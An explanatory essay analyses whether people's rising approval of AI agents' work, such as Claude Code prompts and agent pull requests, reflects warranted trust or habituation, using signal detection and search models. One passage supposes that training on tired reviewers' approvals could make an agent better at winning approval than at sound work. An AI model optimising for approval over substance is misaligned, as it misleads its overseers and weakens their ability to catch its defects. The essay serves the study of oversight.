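# Telling warranted trust from habituation when people approve more AI work over time

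## Rising approval and its two explanations

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a user, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with software tools. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web or move money, and some of its mistakes are serious or impossible to undo. Developers, companies and legislators have mostly chosen to guard against these mistakes by keeping a person in a position to stop the agent. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer, or reviewer, is a person who can approve, reject or interrupt an agent's work. The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that the overseer approves.

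People who oversee an agent for months tend to approve more of its work over time. They may have learned, correctly, that the agent is good or getting better, but they may also have stopped looking closely. The approval record looks much the same in both cases, though whoever is responsible for the agent should respond very differently to each.

### Two overseers at work

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Under its original default settings, it asks the developer for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. When the agent lays out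 a plan and asks for a go-ahead, however, they reject 39 percent.

Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click through by reflex, while granting that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a careful developer would also approve about 97 percent of them. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, since a developer may reject a safe plan because of taste or after thinking of a better one, while there is little to object to in a command that lists a folder's contents.

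The maintainer of an open-source project, who is responsible for what goes into its code, oversees agents more slowly than someone answering permission prompts. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before anyone merges it. The maintainer reads the changed lines, perhaps comments on some, and then approves the change or asks for another attempt. A wrong answer to a permission prompt can do damage in seconds, but a defect missed in code review may go unnoticed for months, so the maintainer gets little early feedback on whether an approval was right.

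Suppose this maintainer approved half of the agent's pull requests in January and three quarters in July. One explanation is that the maintainer has seen earlier changes hold up, has learned which jobs the agent does well, and has perhaps benefited from a better model that the vendor released in the spring. In that case, the evidence justifies approving more. The other explanation is that the two-hundredth pull request looks like the ones before it, so the maintainer skims the summary, sees that the automated tests passed and approves it. If the quality of the work had been falling since January, a maintainer who was learning from it would have approved less by July, while one who had stopped looking would still have approved more.

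### Causes that are neither learning nor lost vigilance

Approval can also rise because the overseer's circumstances change. A maintainer with forty pull requests waiting may approve the doubtful ones just to clear the queue, without thinking any better of the agent or becoming less attentive. The tasks may also get easier if people learn to give the agent only small, well-described jobs. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that approval of agents' pull requests rose with experience among 400 repeat reviewers, and suggested workload, trust calibration and habituation as possible explanations.

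Permission settings also affect approval rates. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule mostly removes prompts that the developer would have approved anyway, so the approval rate among the remaining prompts can fall while the developer checks less than before. An analyst who counted the automatically allowed commands as approvals would instead see a rise. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts with an automated check by default for new sessions on several of its plans, so approval rates from before and after that month cover different sets of decisions.

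Several of these causes can operate at once, sometimes in opposite directions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on Anthropic's study of how much autonomy users give Claude Code, attributes the upward trend to a combination of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a steadily improving product. More ambitious tasks should, if anything, lower approval. The approval rate could therefore stay flat while the overseer grows laxer and the agent takes on harder work.

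### What depends on the answer

If the trust is warranted, an organisation can safely check less. It can approve routine work without review, read a sample of the rest and have its experts focus on the changes that could do serious harm. Full review would then be wasteful. Drawing on fieldwork with scientists who test agents, Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

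If the trust is not warranted, human approval is not a real safeguard. Passi and Singh call such oversight nominal because a pause button or an approval prompt gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions a person would need to act on it. The person is still formally accountable, and Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone in that position, who is better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. An organisation that mistakes this state for warranted trust will probably loosen its remaining checks based on approvals that nobody had thought about.

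### Habituation, complacency, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

Writers on oversight use several terms for failing attention, often interchangeably, though psychologists developed them for different things.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus because of the repetition itself, not because of evidence about quality. *Habituation to pain*, a review of experiments on healthy people, cites the definition that Rankin and others gave in 2009, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes tired muscles and dulled senses, so a developer who has habituated to permission prompts may still be fully alert. Researchers count habituation among the simplest forms of learning, so the usual contrast between "learning" and "habituation" is slightly imprecise. The overseer has learned something in both cases, but a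 habituated overseer has learned only to expect another prompt.

Complacency means checking less than the defect rate and the stakes justify, whatever the cause. The defect rate here is the share of the agent's items that contain a defect the overseer should stop. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions of complacency generally have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only after an error, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular. They describe an alternative, which is to compare how often a person actually monitors with an optimal rate. This is more useful for agents, because an overseer who checks too little can avoid errors for a long time by luck. It also allows for cases where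 a low rate of checking is justified.

Competition for attention plays a large part in this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with several tasks became most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. Reliability made no difference to complacency among people who only had to watch the automated system. A developer who answers prompts while trying to finish a project is plainly in the same position as the people with several tasks.

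Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It affects individual decisions, and an overseer may have it from the first day, so by itself it explains a high approval rate better than a rising one.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how often people detect occasional signals over a long watch. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals as a watch went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment on this problem in 1948, which Shalev (2022) revisits in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so twelve times in twenty minutes, or about once in a hundred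 movements. In Shalev's account, performance dropped sharply after the first half hour and stayed low, but a half-hour break restored it fully. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early loss at about 10 percent, with a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about what exactly declines. A person may lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal (for an overseer, defective work from sound work). Or they may keep the same sensitivity but raise their threshold, the amount of suspicion they need before they report a signal or reject an item. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement to two experimental papers from 1963, one of which attributed the decline to the threshold and the other to sensitivity. They add that people may instead stop paying attention for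 stretches of time. Someone who is looking away reports neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a raised threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

The National Academies' chapter suggests that participants may raise their threshold because, with experience, they form a more rational view of how rare the signals are. Part of this well-known loss of vigilance may therefore be learning. Similarly, an overseer who finds that defects are rare can be right to demand stronger grounds for suspicion, but will miss more defects as a result.

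Timescale helps distinguish the four. The vigilance decrement develops over minutes and a break reverses it, so it cannot by itself raise an approval rate from January to July, though it could do so indirectly if sessions grew longer over those months. Habituation depends on the number of repetitions, which a developer facing a hundred prompts a day accumulates in hours and a maintainer with three pull requests a week over months. It can also outlast a night's rest. Rankin's *Habituation revisited* records that when researchers revised the list of habituation's characteristics, the one they added concerned long-term habituation. Complacency has no fixed timescale, because it depends on how the agent has behaved and on what else the person has to do. It can grow over weeks of good results even if the person isn't tired.

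### The case that oversight erodes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the strongest general argument that rising approval should worry people. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that using an agent erodes the abilities needed to supervise it.

People using an agent want to get something done, but they must also judge whether each step is accurate, safe and wise. The plans, tool calls and pages of reasoning they need to judge arrive faster than anyone can read them. After repeated requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue, and fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

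Over a longer period, someone who no longer writes the code or works through the evidence gets less practice at the reasoning that would expose a mistake, and a newcomer who starts out with an agent may never learn it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

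They also describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next approval easier. In the maintainer's case, the agent may have improved mainly at winning approval.

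The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to calibrate their trust in search engines. It replies that people only have to evaluate the results of a search, but must authorise an agent's actions while a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. It also argues that better explanations and logs would not solve the problem, because reading an explanation draws on the same weakened abilities, and a wrong explanation can anchor the reader's judgement.

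The replies are reasonable, but they mostly don't address the warranted-trust explanation. An overseer may approve more simply because the work has improved, and the paper offers little against this possibility beyond observing that some improvements in reasoning bring new kinds of failure. Its evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' own reports and early studies, such as one that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with a language model. The paper reviews this work and takes a position on it, but doesn't track the same overseers over months as they judge work of known quality. It proposes that organisations watch for a falling rate of disagreement with the agent as a sign of growing acquiescence, but a perfectly attentive overseer would also disagree less often as the agent improved.

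Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people relax and the remaining failures are harder to notice. If so, warranted trust and habituation can both explain rising approval, since the same run of good work that justifies more trust also makes the person less able to catch the exceptions.

### The case for checking a proven agent less

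Every organisation delegates work without checking all of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies what is known about delegation among people to AI agents. It calls for trust calibration, meaning that the trust placed in an agent should match its true capabilities. By this standard, people can trust an agent too little as well as too much.

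Two ideas from the study of organisations support lighter checking. The first is span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. For agents, it is the number a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The second is that monitoring takes time and effort, so a manager may sensibly accept coarser control of routine, low-stakes tasks in order to do less of it. A reviewer who checks a hundred harmless commands closely has less attention left for one that deletes a database. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want oversight to vary with the task. Work that a machine can verify, such as a formal mathematical proof, requires little trust in whoever produced it, and a draft email is easy to correct. A financial trade or a message already sent to a customer calls for stricter control, however good the agent's record.

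Merritt and colleagues allow that shifting attention away from a highly reliable system may be rational, even though it can delay or prevent the discovery of errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act without approval within set bounds, so that people keep their attention for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Both accept less checking in some places, and both would want a reason for it other than the overseer's habit of saying yes.

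Experience can supply that reason. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people raise their estimate of an AI system's reliability when they see it succeed and lower it when they see it fail, although the estimate often lags behind the system's true performance. Because of this lag, an overseer who began by distrusting a good agent will approve a little more each month even if the agent never changes, and every step of that rise can be warranted.

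People learn only from the failures they notice. A maintainer who approves a pull request without noticing its defect will count it as a success unless someone later traces a problem back to it. An overseer who has begun to check less closely therefore sees a better record than the agent has earned. Even if they update sensibly on that record, they may become more confident with each defect they miss.

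## Why the approval rate alone cannot decide

The approval rate depends on both the agent and the overseer. The agent has a defect rate, q. The overseer has a catch rate, h, which is the share of defective items they do not approve, and a false-rejection rate, f, which is the share of sound items they do not approve. An organisation that keeps only the approval record sees only the combined effect of these three rates.

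### One number and three unknowns

A share 1 − q of the items is sound, and the overseer approves 1 − f of those. The remaining share, q, is defective, and the overseer approves 1 − h of those. Adding the two gives

Approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − h)

The last term, q(1 − h), is the escaped-defect rate, the share of all items that are defective and approved. The organisation probably wants to know this rate most, but the approval record does not distinguish defective approved items from sound ones.

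Suppose that in January, 30 percent of an agent's pull requests have defects. The maintainer who reviews them sends back 80 percent of the defective ones and, wrongly, 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of every hundred pull requests, the maintainer approves 63 sound ones and 6 defective ones, so the approval rate is 69 percent. By July it has risen to 83 percent.

A new model may have cut the defect rate to 10 percent while the maintainer reviews exactly as before. The maintainer then approves 81 sound and 2 defective pull requests in every hundred. Alternatively, the agent may be no better, and the maintainer may now catch only 45 percent of the defects and send back 5 percent of the sound work. The maintainer then approves 66.5 sound and 16.5 defective pull requests in every hundred. The approval rate is 83 percent in both cases, but about eight times as many defects get through in the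 second.

| Case | q | h | f | Approval rate | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 80% | 10% | 69% | 6% |
| July, better agent, same reviewing | 10% | 80% | 10% | 83% | 2% |
| July, same agent, laxer reviewing | 30% | 45% | 5% | 83% | 16.5% |
| July, better agent, laxer reviewing | 20% | 65% | 8% | 80.6% | 7% |

Another ten thousand decisions would make the 83 percent estimate more precise but leave q, h and f as uncertain as before. Without further assumptions, an approval rate of 83 percent is compatible with any escaped-defect rate from zero (if the maintainer stopped every defect) to 83 percent (if everything approved was defective).

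The equation is easier to reason about when written as 1 − f − q(h − f). The agent's quality affects approval only through the gap between h and f, which is how much more often the overseer stops bad work than good work. If an overseer rejects 17 percent of items at random, the gap is zero, and they will approve 83 percent of the agent's work regardless of its quality.

This form also shows that a change in the catch rate moves approval only in proportion to q. Suppose the agent improves until only 2 percent of its items are defective. If the catch rate then halves from 80 to 40 percent, escaped defects triple from 0.4 to 1.2 percent of all items, but approval rises by only 0.8 percentage points. A fall in false rejections from 10 to 5 percent would raise approval by 4.9 points, and could be entirely desirable if the maintainer has learned that some odd-looking changes are fine. So with a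 good agent, large changes in approval mostly reflect how the overseer treats sound work, and a collapse in vigilance barely affects the rate.

### Dividing a rise between the agent and the reviewer

The last row of the table is probably closer to real life than the two before it. The agent's defect rate has fallen from 30 to 20 percent, and the maintainer has become somewhat laxer. The approval rate has risen by 11.6 points, and escaped defects have also risen, from 6 to 7 percent, even though the agent produces fewer defects.

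The agent accounts for either well over half or slightly under half of the 11.6-point rise in approval, depending on whether the change in the agent or the change in reviewing is counted first, and that choice is arbitrary. Changing the agent first, with reviewing held at its January standard, raises approval from 69 to 76 percent. This attributes 7.0 points to the agent and the other 4.6 to the change in reviewing. If reviewing changes first, laxer review of the January agent raises approval to 74.9 percent, a rise of 5.9 points, which leaves 5.7 for the agent.

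The 1.3-point discrepancy arises because the two changes interact. A ten-point fall in the defect rate raises approval by 7.0 points when the gap between h and f is 70 points, as in January, but by only 5.7 when the gap is 57 points, as in July. An analyst can average the results from the two orders, which attributes 6.35 points to the agent and 5.25 to the reviewer, but this is just a convention. Even someone who knew every rate exactly could not say what fraction of the rise was really due to the agent.

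It is better to split the change in escaped defects between the agent and the reviewer. Changing the agent first lowers escaped defects by 2 points, and the laxer reviewing then adds 3. If the reviewing changes first, it adds 4.5 points and the change in the agent then removes 3.5. The sizes of the effects depend on the order, but in both orders the agent reduces escaped defects and the laxer reviewing increases them by more. For either calculation, the organisation needs q, h and f at both dates, which requires someone to grade a sample of the work independently.

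### Sensitivity and threshold

We can know that the catch rate fell without knowing why. Signal detection theory can describe the possible reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong.

The theory supposes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Defective items usually arouse more than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some good code looks strange and some bad code looks fine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two groups in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer rejects an item. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which models the overseer of an AI recommendation this way, points out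 that accuracy can change either because the overseer gets better at telling good recommendations from bad or because they become more suspicious. These causes have opposite implications for design, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them.

If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the two rates h and f are enough to calculate both quantities:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

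Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The threshold c is zero when it lies midway between the two groups, and positive when the reviewer needs more suspicion than that before rejecting.

In January the maintainer has h = 0.80 and f = 0.10, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and a c of 0.22. The laxer reviewer of July has h = 0.45 and f = 0.05, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of 0.89. If only the threshold had risen, by enough to cut false rejections to 5 percent, the maintainer would still catch 68 percent of defects. The further drop to 45 percent comes from the maintainer telling good work from bad less accurately.

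A maintainer who had lost no sensitivity could also reach 83 percent approval of the unchanged agent's work, with a high enough threshold for sending it back. They would catch 52 percent of the defects and send back only 2 percent of the sound work, and about 14 percent of all items would be escaped defects.

A lower d′ doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer has become worse at judging code, either. Suppose the maintainer reads 55 percent of the pull requests as carefully as in January and approves the other 45 percent unread. The overall catch rate drops to 44 percent and the false-rejection rate to 5.5 percent, almost exactly the figures for the laxer reviewer. d′ falls even though the maintainer is still just as good at judging the code they read. Skipped reviews presumably need a different remedy from lost skill.

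Rare false rejections also make it hard to tell a loss of sensitivity from a higher threshold for rejecting. Lost sensitivity should produce more false rejections, and a higher threshold should produce fewer. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that this test fails in many vigilance tasks because false alarms start close to zero and have little room to fall. Permission prompts for coding agents are likely to have the same problem. If users approve 97 percent of prompts and nearly all prompts are harmless, the false-rejection rate cannot be much above 3 percent, and detecting a drop to half that rate would take a great many prompts.

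*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that people's threshold for accepting an answer, meaning how much evidence they need, can change without a significant change in accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower threshold for accepting a theme, and in two of the three groups with recommendations it fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. It did not fall significantly among people working alone or with the tool that made no recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling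 whether a theme was present, but their thresholds were no different.

The experiment took about 35 minutes, so it has little bearing on what happens over months. The threshold was also for accepting a theme, which is not quite the same as the threshold for rejecting an agent's work. Still, the experiment suggests that advice can change how much evidence people ask for even when their scores don't show it.

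### The threshold a rational reviewer would choose

A higher threshold lets more defects through, but it can still be the right choice. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the standard way to calculate a threshold's value from how common the targets (here, defects) are, how well the person can distinguish them and what each kind of outcome is worth. The best threshold has the highest average value over many decisions.

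For a reviewer, let E be the cost of an escaped defect and W the cost of wrongly rejecting a sound item, each compared with the correct decision. The reviewer should reject an item when the expected cost of approving it is greater than the expected cost of sending it back. That depends on how suspicious the item looks and on how likely any item was to be defective before the reviewer saw it. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the best threshold is

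c* = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − q)W / (qE)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. As defects become rarer, (1 − q)/q grows and the best threshold rises. The reason is that a strange-looking change from an unreliable agent is quite likely to be defective, whereas the same change from a reliable agent is more likely to be a sound one that happens to look strange. A larger E pulls the threshold back down.

The effect is large. Suppose an escaped defect is one and a half times as bad as a wrong rejection, and d′ is 2.1. When the defect rate is 30 percent, the best threshold catches about 80 percent of defects and rejects about 10 percent of sound work, which is what the maintainer did in January. When the defect rate drops to 10 percent, the best threshold catches only 59 percent of defects and rejects 3 percent of sound work. At the new defect rate, switching from the January threshold to this one raises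 approval from 83 to 92 percent. Escaped defects rise from 2 to 4.1 percent of all items, but the maintainer wrongly rejects far fewer sound changes. If each wrong rejection counts as 1 and each escaped defect as 1.5, the total per hundred items falls from 12 to about 8.8.

So a rational overseer's catch rate can fall by twenty points just because the agent got better, and an auditor who saw only the fall might well call it complacency. The best catch rate also depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped defect is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the reviewer of the improved agent should catch 87 percent of defects, even though that means rejecting 16 percent of sound work. But once the defect rate is down to 1 percent, a reviewer using the best threshold for those same stakes still misses about half the defects. These figures assume that the reviewer's sensitivity is fixed, although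 spending longer on each item would usually raise it.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who take advice from an AI. In its model, a general tendency to accept the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, having no tendency either way works best.

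The laxer reviewer of July has no such excuse. At the original costs, their threshold would suit an agent with a defect rate of about 15 percent, but the true rate is 30 percent. They might sincerely believe the lower rate if they never noticed the defects that escaped. Their threshold would then be reasonable given that belief, but it would still be complacent.

### What people do when targets become rare

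People raise their thresholds when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. Psychologists call the resulting increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched cluttered displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that people gave up each search sooner after a long run of correctly answering "no target".

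*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later demonstrations of the low prevalence effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. The effect has also been hard to get rid of, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Fleck and Mitroff both replicated and challenged this finding in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had twenty young adults look for a tool among up to 18 photographed objects. Targets appeared in 50, 10 or 2 percent of the displays, and the participants missed 10, 19 and 31 percent of them, respectively. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer, and after corrections they missed only 4, 10 and 10 percent. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare target but had already pressed the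 usual key. The difference between 4 and 10 percent was not statistically significant, but it would have been hard to detect with ten people in the group. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves.

A developer clicking through permission prompts can make the same sort of slip, approving a command and noticing the problem half a second later. An undo button would help if the command could be reversed. A slip is less likely to explain a mistaken approval by a maintainer who spends ten minutes on a pull request.

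The error rates in this experiment also suggest that the extra misses came from a higher threshold for reporting a target, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Among participants who could not correct their answers, false alarms fell from 0.70 percent of the displays without a target to 0.22 and then 0.06 percent as targets became rarer. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at all three levels, while the threshold (c) rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. These estimates are tentative because they are based on averages that include only a handful of false alarms in the rarest condition.

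Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across the literature in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a low prevalence of 1 to 30 percent against one of 40 to 60 percent. Thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, which is a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Threshold shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so 1.8 may be too high, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Even so, many null results would have to be missing for a shift that large to disappear.

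The evidence from working professionals is less clear. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work. They spread these over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. The fourteen radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. The false positive rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

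The threshold, c, was higher in the clinic, as expected, but sensitivity, d′, was also lower, at about 1.4 against 1.8. If only the threshold had changed, a miss rate of 30 percent should have come with a false positive rate of about 10 percent, half the rate the radiologists produced. Part of the drop in d′ may be an artefact, because Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single observer, and pooling people with different thresholds tends to lower d′. The two settings also differed in ways other than the number of cancers. Still, the lower d′ could mean that people at work look less carefully for rare things, as well as requiring more evidence before reporting them.

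An overall catch rate can also hide a much lower one for particular kinds of defect. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a maintainer who reliably catches an agent's everyday bugs could still be likely to miss the one change in a thousand that leaks customer data.

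None of this shows that people raise their thresholds by the right amount. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* proposes that people may be trying to make roughly as many misses as false alarms. Someone following that rule would become more lenient as defects grew rarer, which is consistent with the optimal formula, but would ignore how much harm a missed defect could do. The rule would work reasonably well for harmless commands but badly for one that could delete a database.

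Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept showing them that targets were rare. Experiments have found the opposite shift when people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As clear examples of a category become rarer, people widen it to include milder cases. Code review is somewhat similar, since what counts as a defect is partly a matter of judgement and the maintainer rarely learns quickly whether a decision was right. As the agent improved, the maintainer might start sending back changes they would have approved in January, so the approval rate could stay the same.

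## How much checking a calibrated overseer would do

A reviewer decides both how long to look at an item and how suspicious to be of it. If an agent improves, checking less can be right, so a drop in checking is complacent only if it exceeds what the improvement justifies. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to studies of people who monitor automated systems on these grounds, arguing that nobody can call an operator complacent until someone has defined how much monitoring would be optimal. Even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some failures, because it can't watch them all at once.

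*Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on how accident investigators use the word, quotes a related complaint from Moray and Inagaki that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Investigators use the label often. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and incidents involving track workers going back to 2005 and found complacency and over-familiarity in 75 percent of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance allows that some of these findings may just reflect a convenient label. After an accident, investigators already know that someone should have checked, so it is hard for them to judge whether checking would have seemed worthwhile beforehand.

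### An early standard for monitoring

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks and automation handled one of them. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare how a participant actually divided attention with the way that has the lowest penalty.

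Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which fits the usual account of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have moved it away from the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency as the explanation for the poor monitoring overall.

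In their model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. Someone who looked at a proven system less often than at an unproven one would therefore depart from the best pattern for at least one of them. This is surprising if you think a system with a good record should get less attention. Whether someone is judged to check the right amount depends heavily on what the standard takes into account, and a model that weighs the time spent checking against the chance of finding something gives a different answer.

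### Checking as a search for a defect

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) develops a model of that kind for people who check AI drafts. The model is based partly on search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s.

Suppose an item has a defect, and the reviewer looks steadily without knowing where it might be. In each moment they have the same chance of finding it, however long they have already looked. Their chance of finding it within V minutes, which is their catch rate, is then

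h = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who looks for 5 minutes finds 63 percent of the defects, and one who looks for 10 minutes finds 86 percent. The second five minutes achieve much less than the first.

A defect that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that they miss costs c minutes later, for whoever has to deal with it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the chance that the item had a defect and the reviewer has still not found it is q × exp(−V/κ). The next minute turns it up with a probability of roughly 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

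q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

Solving this for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The break-even defect rate is q†. If the agent's defect rate is lower than q†, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves on average, so the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so a missed defect takes ten hours to fix. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

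The stopping rule also determines how many defects get through. The escaped-defect rate is q × exp(−V/κ), and the reviewer always stops when it has fallen to q†. With a worse agent, the reviewer takes longer to reach q†.

| Agent's defect rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped defects | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 90.8% |
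| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | 100% |

The approval rates hold only if the reviewer never rejects sound work. As the agent's defect rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, a calibrated maintainer cuts each review from twelve minutes to fifty seconds and catches about one in seven defects instead of nearly all of them. So neither falling effort nor a falling catch rate proves habituation.

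Until the defect rate drops below q†, a better agent saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of defects that escape. The time saved depends on the proportion by which the defect rate falls, so going from 10 percent to 1 percent saves 11.5 minutes per item, as does going from 50 percent to 5 percent. Easier checking does reduce escapes. If clearer summaries and better tests halve κ to 2.5 minutes, the break-even rate and the number of escaped defects also halve.

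The same formula applies to permission prompts. If a developer needs ten seconds on average to spot a harmful command and an hour to undo one, reading the prompts is worthwhile only if more than about 1 command in 360 is harmful. If the harm would take a forty-hour week to undo, the break-even rate drops to 1 in 14,400.

### The cost of misplaced trust

A reviewer has to choose a checking time using the defect rate they believe in. Suppose they think it is m times lower than it is. They then spend κ ln(m) fewer minutes on each item and let through m times as many defects. Once the cost of those defects is included, Lijo shows that the average loss per item is

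κ(m − 1 − ln m)

This holds as long as the reviewer still checks a little. If an agent has a 10 percent defect rate and the maintainer believes the rate is 1 percent, m is 10. The maintainer saves about 12 minutes per pull request, but 8.5 percent of pull requests now have defects that escape review, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per pull request.

This maintainer spends fifty seconds on a review, the same as the calibrated overseer of an agent that really does have a 1 percent defect rate, and both catch 15 percent of the defects. The maintainer lets through ten times as many defects as the overseer, but their approval rates of 98.5 and 99.8 percent would be hard to tell apart in a few months of records.

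Small errors in estimating the defect rate make little difference. A reviewer who underestimates it by half loses about a minute and a half per item. Too much trust is worse than too much suspicion, since underestimating the rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes, while overestimating it tenfold loses 7. Reviewers should therefore be accused of complacency only when they check far less than the optimum, not when they fall a minute or two short.

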